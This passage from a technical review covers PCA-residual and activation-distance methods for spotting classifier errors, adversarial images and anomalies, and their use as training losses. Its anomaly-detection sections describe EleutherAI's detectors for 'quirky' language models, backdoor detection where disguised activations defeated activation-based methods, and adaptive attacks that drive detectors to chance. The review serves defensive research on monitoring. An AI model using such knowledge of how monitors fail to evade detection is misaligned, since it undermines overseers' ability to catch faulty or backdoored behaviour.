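Ketha and Ramaswamy say that the reasons for this success are largely unclear. The label proportions may explain part of it. With ten classes and 80% of the labels redrawn, about 28% of the digits labelled 7 really are 7s, and each of the other nine digits makes up about 8%. The true 7s are still the largest group, so they can have the most influence on the subspace. Simpler methods, such as choosing the class with the nearest average vector, did comparably well, so PCA isn't essential to the effect.

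Fitting the subspaces with the true labels, without retraining the network, gave still better results. Even when Ketha and Ramaswamy had redrawn every MNIST label at random, subspaces fitted this way to the last hidden layer classified 95% of the test digits correctly. Activations can therefore keep information about the right answer that the output layer does not use. However, the networks were deliberately extreme cases, trained without the usual safeguards against memorisation. For several of them, stopping training early would have brought the network's own accuracy close to that of the subspaces.

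Ketha and Ramaswamy did not test the subspaces as an error detector, but a user could flag every input on which the nearest subspace and the network disagree. In the MNIST example, the subspaces classify 80% of the digits correctly and the network 34%, so the subspaces are right and the network is wrong on at least 46% of the digits. Flagging disagreements would therefore catch at least 46 of every 66 network errors, or about 70%. For networks trained on true labels, the subspaces and the network were about equally accurate in most cases, so the same calculation does not guarantee that the rule would catch any errors.

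## Tests with adversarial and anomalous inputs

The residual can reveal an adversarial example only if the attacker's change moves the activation vector away from the principal subspace, so we need to know where the activations of altered images lie.

### Evidence that attacks leave the manifold

Natural images occupy a small region of pixel space, so training a network on them does little to control how its output changes in directions that lead out of that region. Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, describe a popular hypothesis based on this. Under this hypothesis, adversarial images lie at right angles to the manifold of natural images, and the network's decisions are highly sensitive in those directions. A small step off the manifold could then change the label while hardly changing the picture.

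Early tests supported the hypothesis. Hendrycks and Gimpel, in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that adversarial images put abnormal weight on the lower-ranked principal components. Jha, Jang and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Data Manifolds*, found that adversarial examples lay further than ordinary images from a low-dimensional manifold containing the training samples, and that the distance grew with the confidence of the attack. They concentrated on projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit.

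In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the PCA residual itself on CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into comparable vectors. They kept the top ten components of the vectors for clean photographs. Attacked photographs had longer residuals, but the attacks also moved the vectors in directions of high variance, and the clean and attacked distributions differed most along the first 20 components. The residual includes components 11 to 20, so some of the extra length may come from directions in which clean vectors vary a lot.

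Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They assume that the vectors follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and derive the best result an attacker can achieve from a clean vector $z$:

$$z' = c\,(\Sigma + cI)^{-1} z, \qquad c > 0.$$

Along a principal component with variance $\lambda_i$, this multiplies the coordinate by $c/(\lambda_i + c)$. With $c = 1$, a coordinate with variance 4 shrinks to 20% of its size, and one with variance 0.04 shrinks to 96%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that attacks suppress movement along the manifold and amplify movement away from it. However, the factor is always below 1, so for centred vectors the formula makes the residual slightly shorter while increasing its share of the vector's length. The formula therefore supports using a relative residual, as Guan and colleagues do, but doesn't explain why the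 residuals in CLIP got longer.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a reason why small changes can fool a network. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with probability above 0.9. The resulting images filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 pixel dimensions, whereas natural images of one class fill roughly 10 to 20. In a simplified model that treats the class region as an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension increases from a few to all 3,072.

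The noise at the start of each search probably accounts for some of the high dimension. But across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better, so the measured dimension also reflects a property of the network. These regions contain every input that a network labels confidently, rightly or wrongly, so they are much larger than the canonical manifold. They also lie in pixel space, so we can't infer from their size where an adversarial example's hidden activations lie.

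### Leaving every class or joining the wrong one

An adversarial example can have activations in the wrong place without being far from normal data. Jha and colleagues list three situations that Feinman and colleagues identified as sources of adversarial examples. Applied to activations, they have different consequences for a detector:

- The example lies far from the whole data manifold. A proof in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) confirms that its residual can still be zero if it has stayed within the principal subspace.
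- The example lies on the wrong class's part of the manifold, away from the class boundary. Its residual looks normal, and comparing it with the predicted class doesn't help, for the same reason that CANARY misses errors typical of the wrong class.
- The example lies near the boundary, close to the parts of the manifold that belong to two classes. Here separate surfaces for each class have an advantage over a single subspace.

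In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš investigated how close adversarial examples lie to class manifolds. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on MNIST, and a deeper convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They approximated each class manifold locally by the convex hull of nearby training examples, rather than with PCA. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those examples, with non-negative weights that sum to one.

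Layers have different numbers of units, so distances in one layer are not directly comparable with distances in another. Pócoš and colleagues dealt with this by translating each activation vector back into pixels:

1. Find the training activations nearest to the adversarial example's activation vector, whatever their class.
2. Find the weighted average of these that comes closest to the vector, and record the weights.
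3. Average the corresponding training images with the same weights.
4. Measure how far the averaged image lies from the convex hull of nearby images of the true class, and from that of the predicted class.

In almost all cases, the distance to the predicted class fell as the example passed through the network. The distance fell gradually in the fully connected network, and mostly in the last few hidden layers of the other two.

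PGD had the greatest effect. After several layers of the fully connected and CIFAR-10 networks, almost all the training activations nearest to the PGD examples came from the wrong class. Examples from the L1 and L2 attacks often kept more neighbours from the true class, even late in the network. An attack that changed as few pixels as possible fell in between, with slightly more neighbours from the wrong class.

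The difference may come from when each attack stops. PGD searches for the most misleading image within its limit, while the other attacks search for a small change just large enough to alter the label. The total size of the change is a less likely explanation, because on CIFAR-10 the few-pixel attack changed images more than PGD did (an average Euclidean distance of 2.19 against 1.46) but moved fewer of their neighbours to the wrong class.

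Pócoš and colleagues also measured how thoroughly the activations of adversarial examples mixed with those of ordinary test images in the MNIST networks, because counting neighbours from two classes can't show whether a vector lies outside both. The two groups were well mixed, though less so near the output, and PGD examples separated earlier in the network than the other adversarial examples. Noise patterns that the networks labelled with at least 95% confidence stayed almost completely separate from the test images.

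This is evidence that many adversarial examples don't leave the normal region, but they could still have longer residuals than normal inputs. Directions with large variance contribute most to the distances between neighbours, so a small shift in a direction where normal activations hardly vary could lengthen the residual without changing which training examples are nearest.

Rezaei (2026), in *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, also found that the type of attack matters. Like the squared residual $Q$, Rezaei's tail energy score measures how much of an activation vector lies along the last directions of a basis, but this basis comes from the layer's weights, not from PCA on activations. On wide residual networks, the score helped detect attacks based on APGD, a refinement of PGD. It worked less well against FAB,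 which looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which searches at random without using gradients. The scores of images from these two attacks overlapped more with those of clean images.

### PCA as a defence

PCA can also filter out part of an attack before the image reaches the network. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) uses PCA to reduce the dimensionality of the data during both training and classification, and presents such linear transformations as a feasible defence. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) ask whether sparse PCA, whose components each use only a few input values, would work better than standard PCA. However, *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) found that a PCA input layer made adversarially trained networks less accurate on both clean and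 attacked images.

Gupte and colleagues ran PCA on one image at a time. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high becomes 224 rows of 672 numbers, and each row serves as a data point. The defence then has four steps:

1. Remove the principal components one at a time, starting with the least important, and rebuild the photograph after each removal.
2. Stop when the network's label changes. Record the number of components left and the score of the new label.
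3. Use these two numbers to judge whether the photograph is adversarial, with a classifier trained on clean and adversarial examples.
4. If it is, replace the original label with the new one.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 on photographs from ten ImageNet categories. FGSM is an attack that changes the image in a single step, and $\epsilon$ sets the attack strength. The last column shows how often the network ranked the true label second for the attacked image.

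| Attack | Detection accuracy | New label correct | Second choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.0% | 100% | 96.4% |
| DeepFool, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 83.5% | 46.8% | 8.8% |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 79.5% | 55.5% | 10.2% |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 58.5% | 37.6% | 0.6% |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.03$ | 69.5% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 81.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The defence countered the Carlini–Wagner attack completely and did worst against FGSM, the simplest attack. At the strongest FGSM setting, it detected the attack fairly well but almost never recovered the true label.

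Gupte and colleagues suggest that the Carlini–Wagner attack is easy to undo because it searches for a minimal change, which leaves the wrong class just ahead of the true one. That can't be the full explanation, because DeepFool is also designed to cross the nearest class boundary, yet the true label was rarely the network's second choice after a DeepFool attack.

The method measures how easily a label changes when the image loses detail. It uses neither hidden activations nor a reference set of correctly classified images, so these results provide little evidence about the canonical manifold. Attackers who take the detector into account have defeated PCA-based detection, and Gupte and colleagues suspect that their own defence has the same weakness.

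### EleutherAI's anomaly-detection experiments

The research group EleutherAI tested activation distances on language models that it had trained to answer questions in two ways. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 12 sets of questions, including arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow a fixed rule that was only sometimes right when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

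EleutherAI tested whether detectors fitted only to normal examples could detect Bob-like behaviour. It fitted them to the easiest quarter of the questions, using four Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using 12 other names of each type. An earlier version used only two names, so a detector could succeed just by telling the two names apart.

None of the scores was a PCA residual. The table shows the average AUROC of the main activation-based scores after combining evidence from different layers.

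| Score | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the mean, scaled by the variance in every direction | 0.871 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated a vector is compared with its neighbours | 0.846 |
| PCA Mahalanobis distance | In-subspace distance along the leading components | 0.796 |
| Quantum entropy | Mahalanobis distance combined with distance along the direction in which the test data vary most unusually | 0.936 |

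Quantum entropy had an advantage because it used the unlabelled test examples as a group. The method therefore suits a user reviewing a batch of past answers, but not one who has to catch the first anomaly as it happens.

The full Mahalanobis distance outperformed the PCA version, which is indirect evidence that the discarded directions contained useful information. This doesn't show how well the plain residual would have done, because the residual doesn't scale those directions by their variance.

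Performance varied widely between tasks. The full Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.000 on city populations and 0.988 on the hemispheres of cities, but only 0.568 on judging whether one statement follows from another. Its average AUROC was almost the same where the Alice and Bob answers agreed (0.866) as where they differed (0.856), so it was detecting Bob-like prompts or processing, and not wrong answers in particular.

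Detection was weaker on a second model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detection on Llama still worked well for arithmetic, but many results on other topics were close to chance. This is probably partly because some of the Llama models learned the Bob-like behaviour only weakly, though detection was also poor on the sentiment questions, where the behaviour was strong. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

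EleutherAI also tried using the Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial images in an exploratory experiment. It reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard image classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a robust classifier, one designed to resist adversarial changes. A method that estimated how much replacing internal activations would affect the output did marginally better than chance on the robust classifier. EleutherAI did not test whether an attacker could fool the detectors themselves.

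One possible explanation is that small pixel changes move the activations of a robust network less. The attacks that still succeed may be on images that were already near a class boundary and whose activations look ordinary. If so, activation distances work best on the networks that are easiest to attack.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) estimates how far a model's behaviour on an input depends on trusted examples, instead of measuring distances between activations. Its main tests are on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger activates. On language models, the method's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, even where attempts to disguise the activations had made activation-based methods fail. The evidence that it detects adversarial images is preliminary.

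### Fixed attacks and attackers who know the detector

Recent tests on images mostly use older networks and distances other than the PCA residual. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) compares the activations of a ResNet-20 with class averages at each layer, and reports detecting 80.28% of adversarial examples. It uses adversarial examples to choose the threshold, so the figure doesn't show how well a threshold set on normal data alone would work.

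Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured the PCA residual but didn't use it in their detectors. One of these uses a vector's average distance to the ten nearest clean vectors (k-NN). Another uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which uses the spacing of a vector's neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data fill around it. They tested both on two versions of CLIP and on ALBEF and TCL, two networks that also combine image and text into a joint representation.

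Results against fixed attacks were often close to perfect, but they depended on the attack. For CLIP on ImageNet photographs, k-NN had an AUROC of 0.997 when the attack targeted the image alone. On ALBEF, the AUROC of k-NN fell from 0.986 to 0.519 when the attack targeted the joint representation instead of the image representation. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell only from 0.999 to 0.814.

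Hasanebrahimi and colleagues then tested adaptive attacks, which take the detector into account. The table gives AUROCs for attacks on images from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Network | k-NN, fixed | k-NN, adaptive | LID, fixed | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.985 | 0.838 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 1.000 | 0.612 | 0.994 | 0.316 |
| ALBEF | 0.998 | 0.514 | 0.950 | 0.718 |
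| TCL | 0.961 | 0.513 | 0.909 | 0.772 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe their method as robust under these conditions, which is fair for LID on COCO, another collection of captioned photographs, where its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.95. The description doesn't fit the k-NN results on ALBEF and TCL in the table, which are close to chance, or the LID result on the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, where attacked images usually scored as more normal than clean ones.

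Passing a test against a fixed attack shows that the score can detect how that attack, at the settings tested, changes the network's activations. This can be useful against people who reuse published attacks without knowing which detector they face, but it doesn't show whether the score would detect other attacks. A test set of ordinary photographs can predict performance on later photographs from the same source, whereas an attacker can respond to the detector by changing how the inputs are made.

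## Experiments that use the distance as a training signal

Developers can also add the distance to the training loss, so that the network learns to keep its activations close to the canonical manifold. They hope this will reduce its mistakes.

None of the studies discussed here trains a network on the distance from a principal subspace fitted only to correctly classified examples. They test related losses, which differ in how the surface used to measure distance is chosen and in what can change during training.

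### The loss and its gradient

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a task loss $L_{\text{task}}$. For a classifier this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The residual loss adds a penalty with a weight $\beta$ that the user chooses:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert r\rVert^2, \qquad r = P(h-\mu), \qquad P = I - V_kV_k^{\top}.$$

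The matrix $P$ is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The gradient of half the squared residual with respect to the activation vector is therefore the residual itself:

$$\nabla_h\,\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2 = P^{\top}P(h-\mu) = P(h-\mu) = r.$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the penalty replaces $h$ with $h-\eta\beta r$. The step multiplies the residual by $1-\eta\beta$ and leaves the position within the subspace unchanged, because $V_k^{\top}r=0$.

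In the earlier four-point example, B is (3, 1, 1) and its residual is (0, 0, 1). With $\eta\beta=0.1$, the first step moves B to (3, 1, 0.9) and the second to (3, 1, 0.81), so it approaches (3, 1, 0). D, the cat that the network labels a dog, has a residual of zero, so the penalty leaves it among the dogs. Only the task loss, which uses the correct label, can move it.

Penalising the in-subspace distance as well would not solve this. The gradient of half of $T^2$ at D is (−0.5, 0, 0), so a gradient descent step moves D towards the overall mean, which lies in the gap between the dogs and the cats. This is the right direction for D, but the penalty also moves every correctly classified dog into the gap.

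If training could adjust $h$ freely, it would converge where the two gradients cancel, at $r = -\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla_h L_{\text{task}}$. So some residual remains wherever moving $h$ further off the surface would still reduce the task loss. A large $\beta$ shrinks this residual, but it also reduces accuracy if the network needs directions off the surface to tell classes apart.

Training changes $h$ only by changing the weights. Let $J$ be the matrix of how much each number in $h$ changes with each weight. One step on the penalty then changes $h$ by about $-\eta\beta JJ^{\top}r$, which may not be in the same direction as $r$. Suppose the weights that control the third number also affect the first, so that $JJ^{\top}r$ is (0.5, 0, 1) for B. Then the step moves B to (2.95, 1, 0.9), which is closer to the plane and also slightly closer to the dogs. The same weight change also moves the vectors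 of other inputs, including D, in ways that depend on the network.

### Changing the weights, the surface or the input

The effect of the loss depends on what the user holds fixed. If the network and the inputs stay the same and only the surface can change, minimising the average squared residual is PCA. If the surface stays fixed and the weights can change, the loss trains the network. If the network and the surface stay fixed, the user can alter one input until its activation vector lies closer to the surface. Altering that input affects no others, and may either repair it or disguise a fault in it.

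A user who trains the weights also has to decide whether to refit the surface, because a frozen surface describes an earlier version of the network. Suppose two hidden units swap roles during training and the output weights change to match. The network's answers stay the same, but the residuals can change completely, so the penalty discourages a harmless change. With a large $\beta$, the penalty mostly keeps the network close to its earlier state.

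Refitting the surface every few passes through the data avoids this problem, but the surface then moves with the activations and is no longer a fixed reference. If the loss updates both together, they can converge on values that are useless for classification.

### Lowering the loss without better answers

The simplest shortcut is to shrink all the activations towards their mean. If the network replaces each $h$ with $\mu+s(h-\mu)$, divides its output weights by $s$ and adjusts its constants, the logits stay the same while the squared residual is multiplied by $s^2$. With $s=0.1$, the penalty falls by 99%. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages this because the output weights grow tenfold. Dividing the residual by the length of $h-\mu$ removes the shortcut, because both shrink by the same factor.

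The penalty can also move a vector to a part of the surface where the wrong class lies. Suppose B's photograph shows a dog. The penalty moves its vector towards (3, 1, 0), which is closer to the cats, at 3.9 on the first axis, than to the dogs, at 0.1. During training, the label is known, so the user can measure the distance from the correct class's surface instead. For a new input, only the predicted class is known, and moving the vector towards that class's surface reinforces the network's prediction, even if it is wrong.

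Fitting the surface to correct answers early in training can reinforce early mistakes. Suppose the network classifies 90% of one class correctly and 10% of another, with 500 training images of each. The surface is then fitted to 450 activation vectors from the first class and 50 from the second. Activations from the second class lie further from the surface, so the penalty pushes them hardest, towards directions that mainly fit the first class. Starting the penalty later and refitting the surface as accuracy improves would reduce this bias.

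Finally, training on the distance can spoil it as a detector. Once the network has learned to produce short residuals, it may produce them for unfamiliar inputs too. In the extreme case, a layer projects every activation vector onto the subspace, so all residuals are zero, including those of foreign images and misclassified inputs. After training on the distance, a user needs to set a new threshold on held-out data and test whether the distance still separates correctly classified inputs from the rest.

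### Assigning each class its own directions

Choosing the surfaces before training avoids fitting them to early mistakes. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, did this with ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 512 numbers in its penultimate layer. They trained it from scratch on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories. Each class gets five of the 512 numbers, and the remaining 12 belong to no class. For a training image with label $y$, the penalty is the mean square of the 507 numbers that don't belong to its class:

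$$L_{\text{CCAR}} = \frac{1}{507}\sum_{j\notin I_y} h_j^2,$$

where $I_y$ is the set of five numbers assigned to class $y$. This is the squared residual from a five-dimensional subspace through the origin, divided by 507. Samanta and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 3 and applied it from the first pass through the data.

The penalty changed the activations, but much less than it would have if each image used only its class's five numbers. In that case, 99% of the numbers would be zero. With the penalty, about 58% were zero on CIFAR-100, compared with 11% after ordinary training, and 28% were zero on ImageNet-100, which also has 100 classes. The classes also separated better. On CIFAR-100, the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them rose from 0.77 to 2.44.

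Samanta and colleagues measured accuracy with a linear probe. They discarded the trained output layer, froze the rest of the network and trained a new linear classifier on its activations. They repeated this with increasing shares of random labels and compared CCAR with several other losses added to the cross-entropy. One, a contrastive loss, brings together the activations of two altered copies of a picture and pushes apart those of different pictures. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100.

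| Random labels | Cross-entropy alone | Contrastive loss added | CCAR | Projection penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.46 | 75.65 | 75.69 | 75.65 |
| 50% | 70.11 | 74.84 | 75.15 | 74.97 |
| 80% | 63.37 | 73.87 | 74.67 | 74.02 |
| 90% | 52.74 | 72.34 | 74.21 | 72.89 |

CCAR performs much better than cross-entropy alone, but the contrastive loss achieves most of the same gain without assigning directions to classes. On ImageNet-100 with 90% random labels, CCAR reached 79.98% and the contrastive loss reached 79.50%, a difference smaller than the variation between CCAR's runs.

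Of these results, the last column comes closest to testing the residual loss. It uses the penalty $\lVert(I-P_y)h\rVert^2$, where $P_y$ projects onto a subspace for class $y$ that Samanta and colleagues derive from the class's statistics. They do not say whether they use PCA, whether the statistics come from correctly classified examples, or how often they recompute the subspace. With clean labels, the penalty improved on cross-entropy by about 1.2 percentage points and matched the preassigned directions. With 90% random labels, it was 1.3 points worse than the preassigned directions, perhaps because class statistics become unreliable when most labels are wrong.

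It is also unclear from the description of the experiment whether the random labels were used to train the whole network or only the new linear classifier. This matters because CCAR's penalty depends on the labels. If 90% of them were random during the main training, CCAR would have pushed most images into the wrong class's directions, and a loss of only 1.5 points of accuracy would be surprising. If only the linear classifier received random labels, the experiment shows the weaker result that CCAR's activations are easy to classify even when the classifier is trained on poor labels.

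Samanta and colleagues also tested altered images. CCAR was more accurate than cross-entropy under random pixel noise and the single-step FGSM attack, but about the same under PGD with 20 steps. Their theory gives a guarantee that seems to conflict with this. If an image's activation vector $h$ lies entirely within its class's five directions, and each class's output weights $w_c$ lie within that class's own directions, a shift $\delta$ can't change the label to class $c$ as long as

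$$\lVert\delta\rVert < \frac{w_y^{\top}h}{\lVert w_y-w_c\rVert}.$$

But the guarantee limits the shift in the activation vector, and PGD searches for small pixel changes that the network's layers amplify into large shifts. The activations also only partly satisfy the condition.

*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* reports that a stricter constraint, a PCA input layer, lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images with their correct labels. The projection removes the discarded directions completely, including any detail a robust network could have used, but an attacker can still move the image in the remaining directions. The projection acted on the input, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from a mild penalty on hidden activations. Together with the PGD result, though, it gives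 little reason to expect that a flat surface will protect a network against iterative attacks.

### Pulling familiar images in and pushing others away

The penalties described so far use only images from the known classes. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* adds outlier images that stand in for unfamiliar inputs. Its method, RecOE, trains two subspaces along with the network, one for familiar images and one for outliers.

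1. Rescale each penultimate activation vector to length 1 and subtract a mean, which is separate for each subspace.
2. Compute the squared residual from the familiar subspace, $E_{\text{in}}$, and from the outlier subspace, $E_{\text{out}}$.
3. For a familiar image, add the loss $E_{\text{in}}+\max(0,\,m-E_{\text{out}})$, where $m$ is a margin. For an outlier, swap the two residuals.
4. Add a small penalty on overlap between the subspaces, and the usual cross-entropy on familiar images.
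5. Score a new image by $S=E_{\text{out}}-E_{\text{in}}$, so that a high score indicates a familiar image.

The first term in the third step pulls each vector towards its own surface, and the second pushes it away from the other surface until the residual reaches $m$. Rescaling the vectors prevents the network from lowering the loss just by shortening them.

On ImageNet, the margin is set to 5, which is larger than any possible residual, because a vector of length 1 minus a mean of length at most 1 has a squared length of at most 4. The loss therefore simplifies to $5-S$ for a familiar image and $5+S$ for an outlier. Training directly raises the detection score on familiar images and lowers it on outliers, so the score works as a learned classifier of the two.

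The ImageNet experiment fine-tuned ResNet-50 for four passes through the data, using outliers from ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with many more categories. Each subspace had 512 dimensions out of 2,048. The table compares the fine-tuned network's AUROC with that of cosine kernel PCA and Mahalanobis++ (the Mahalanobis distance on rescaled vectors), two scores that leave the network unchanged.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
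|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine kernel PCA | 0.834 | 0.800 | 0.737 | 0.983 | 0.839 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.907 | 0.841 | 0.789 | 0.988 | 0.881 |
| RecOE | 0.984 | 0.913 | 0.857 | 0.888 | 0.911 |

RecOE has the best average, well above the 0.816 of standard outlier exposure, which trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it receives an outlier. But RecOE is far worse on textures than either untrained score. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it accepts 55% of texture images, compared with 8% for cosine kernel PCA. This is probably because the training outliers, which come from ImageNet-21K, resemble the plants and animals of iNaturalist much more than they resemble close-ups of surfaces. Training made the distance better at recognising foreign images similar to the training outliers but worse at recognising others.

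On CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, RecOE reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.975 for standard outlier exposure and 0.959 for Mahalanobis++. Without the loss term that pushes vectors away from the opposite surface, RecOE's AUROC fell to 0.946, below that of Mahalanobis++, which needs no training, and the share of foreign images accepted rose from 4% to 29%. Without the term that pulls vectors towards their own surface, the AUROC was 0.958. A loss that only shortens residuals, such as the plain residual loss, can therefore leave foreign images close to familiar ones, because it has no term that pushes them apart.

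RecOE gets most of its gain over earlier PCA scores without changing the network. With ResNet-50 frozen and only the two subspaces trained, the AUROC on ImageNet was 0.882. Training the network as well raised it to 0.907 in the comparable version, which uses the full dimension of both subspaces from the start. (The main version, which gives the 0.911 in the table, starts with half the dimensions and adds the rest in stages.) Some of the rise in AUROC may come from fine-tuning in general, since the network's accuracy on ImageNet also rose from 68.7% to 75.7%, and the other outlier methods raised accuracy to between 73% and 76%.

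The outlier subspace added little, since a version with only the familiar subspace reached 0.906. That version still appears to have used the outlier images as examples to push away, so it doesn't show how well training on familiar images alone would work.

RecOE had mixed results when the familiar images and the outliers were harder to tell apart. In one experiment, the familiar images came from 100 ImageNet classes and the outliers from 800 others. RecOE had a lower AUROC than standard outlier exposure (0.808 against 0.858), but it accepted fewer foreign images at the usual threshold (64% against 69%). All of these experiments concern foreign images, and none tests whether the trained distance can detect the network's own mistakes.

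### Moving a single vector to a better place

The residual can't move D to the cats because its gradient has no component along the surface. A loss that pulls D towards a point can, if the user knows which point is right. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses such a loss for a different purpose. To learn what information a part of an activation vector encodes, researchers often overwrite that part with the values it takes on another input and observe how the output changes. This can create a vector that the network never produces on its own, and the effect of such a vector on the output may reveal little about how the network normally works.

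Their method keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only a linear transformation that determines which part of the vector to overwrite. The *counterfactual latent loss* compares the altered vector $\hat h$ with a target $h^*$, the average of natural vectors that have the properties the change was meant to produce:

$$L_{\text{CL}} = \frac12\lVert\hat h-h^*\rVert^2-\frac12\cos(\hat h,h^*).$$

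The gradient of the first term is $\hat h-h^*$, so a gradient descent step moves the vector directly towards the target. If the target for D were the centre of the cats, (3.9, 1, 0), this gradient would be (−3.9, 0, 0), and the step would move D along the first axis towards that centre.

Grant and colleagues compared this loss with the usual one on an artificial task with ten classes, two meaningful features and 16 noise dimensions. The usual loss only requires the altered vector to produce the intended output. They measured the gap between the altered and natural vectors with the earth mover's distance, the average distance one set of points has to move to match the other. The counterfactual latent loss reduced this gap along the two features from 0.032 to 0.007. The share of alterations that produced the intended output was nearly the same, at 0.999 compared with 0.997. Adding the loss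 with a small weight also reduced the gap in a language model based on Llama, without lowering accuracy.

They then trained the transformation on one group of classes and tested it on another. The counterfactual latent loss did better than the usual loss, and across 30 training runs, a larger gap went with lower accuracy on the new classes ($R^2=0.73$). But the 30 runs combine three versions of the loss, so the correlation could partly reflect other differences between the losses.

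An average can also be a poor target. Grant and colleagues describe a small hand-built circuit in which a positive score means class A. Class A has two typical vectors, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores exactly 0, so the circuit does not assign it to class A. Both PCA distances would be zero for this vector, because it is the class mean and lies on the line through the two examples. The circuit is artificial, but it shows that moving activations towards the middle of a class does not always make the answer more secure.

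In the same circuit, Grant and colleagues add the difference between the class averages to a vector from class B. This changes its label to A, but in one case only because it activates a unit that is inactive for every natural input. They warn that a smaller gap between the altered and natural vectors makes such hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Changing the input

A user can also keep the whole network fixed and change the picture. A classifier trained on upright objects often misreads rotated ones, so Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, search for a version of the input that looks more familiar to the classifier:

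$$g^* = \arg\min_{g\in G} S(g^{-1}\cdot x).$$

Here $G$ is a set of transformations, such as rotations, changes of scale and shears, and $S$ is a score that is high for unfamiliar inputs. The classifier then labels the transformed picture $(g^*)^{-1}\cdot x$. Restricting the search to these transformations matters because a search over all pixel changes could lower the score by adding meaningless noise, much as an adversarial attack does.

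Lindner and colleagues compared about twenty scores and nine search methods on handwritten characters, sketches and three-dimensional shapes. Distances to stored training activations or to class averages worked best. ViM outperformed scores based on the logits alone but did worse than those distances. They did not include the plain PCA residual in the comparison.

The largest test used SI-Score, a collection of ImageNet objects rotated and placed on new backgrounds. For each picture, the method tested 17 equally spaced rotations and kept the one whose activation vector lay closest to the training vectors of the predicted class. This raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 48.0% to 60.7%. Averaging the network's predictions over 16 rotations gave 54.9%, and minimising a score based on the logits gave 48.3%.

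Searches that found lower scores did not always recover the right label more often. Lindner and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest that any method found and 1 was the highest. On one set of handwritten characters, random search averaged 0.46 and reached 87.0% accuracy, while a search that adjusted one transformation at a time averaged 0.22 but reached only 83.0%.

The search also made the classifier much less accurate on untransformed pictures. On upright characters from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, the method reached 64.4%, compared with 83.2% for a network retrained on transformed characters. Every unnecessary transformation distorts the picture, and some poses are ambiguous. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so its activations may be normal for the wrong digit. This is the same failure as D's, except that here the search may have caused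 it.

To limit the harm, Lindner and colleagues add two gates. The search runs only if the original picture's score exceeds a threshold, and the classifier uses the transformed version from the search only if it scores lower than the original. The second gate can't prevent the error with the upside-down 6, whose new score may be lower, so most of the protection must come from the first. With suitable thresholds, the gates preserved most of the accuracy on upright inputs and much of the gain on transformed ones, although some transformed pictures weren't corrected because their scores didn't exceed the first gate's threshold.

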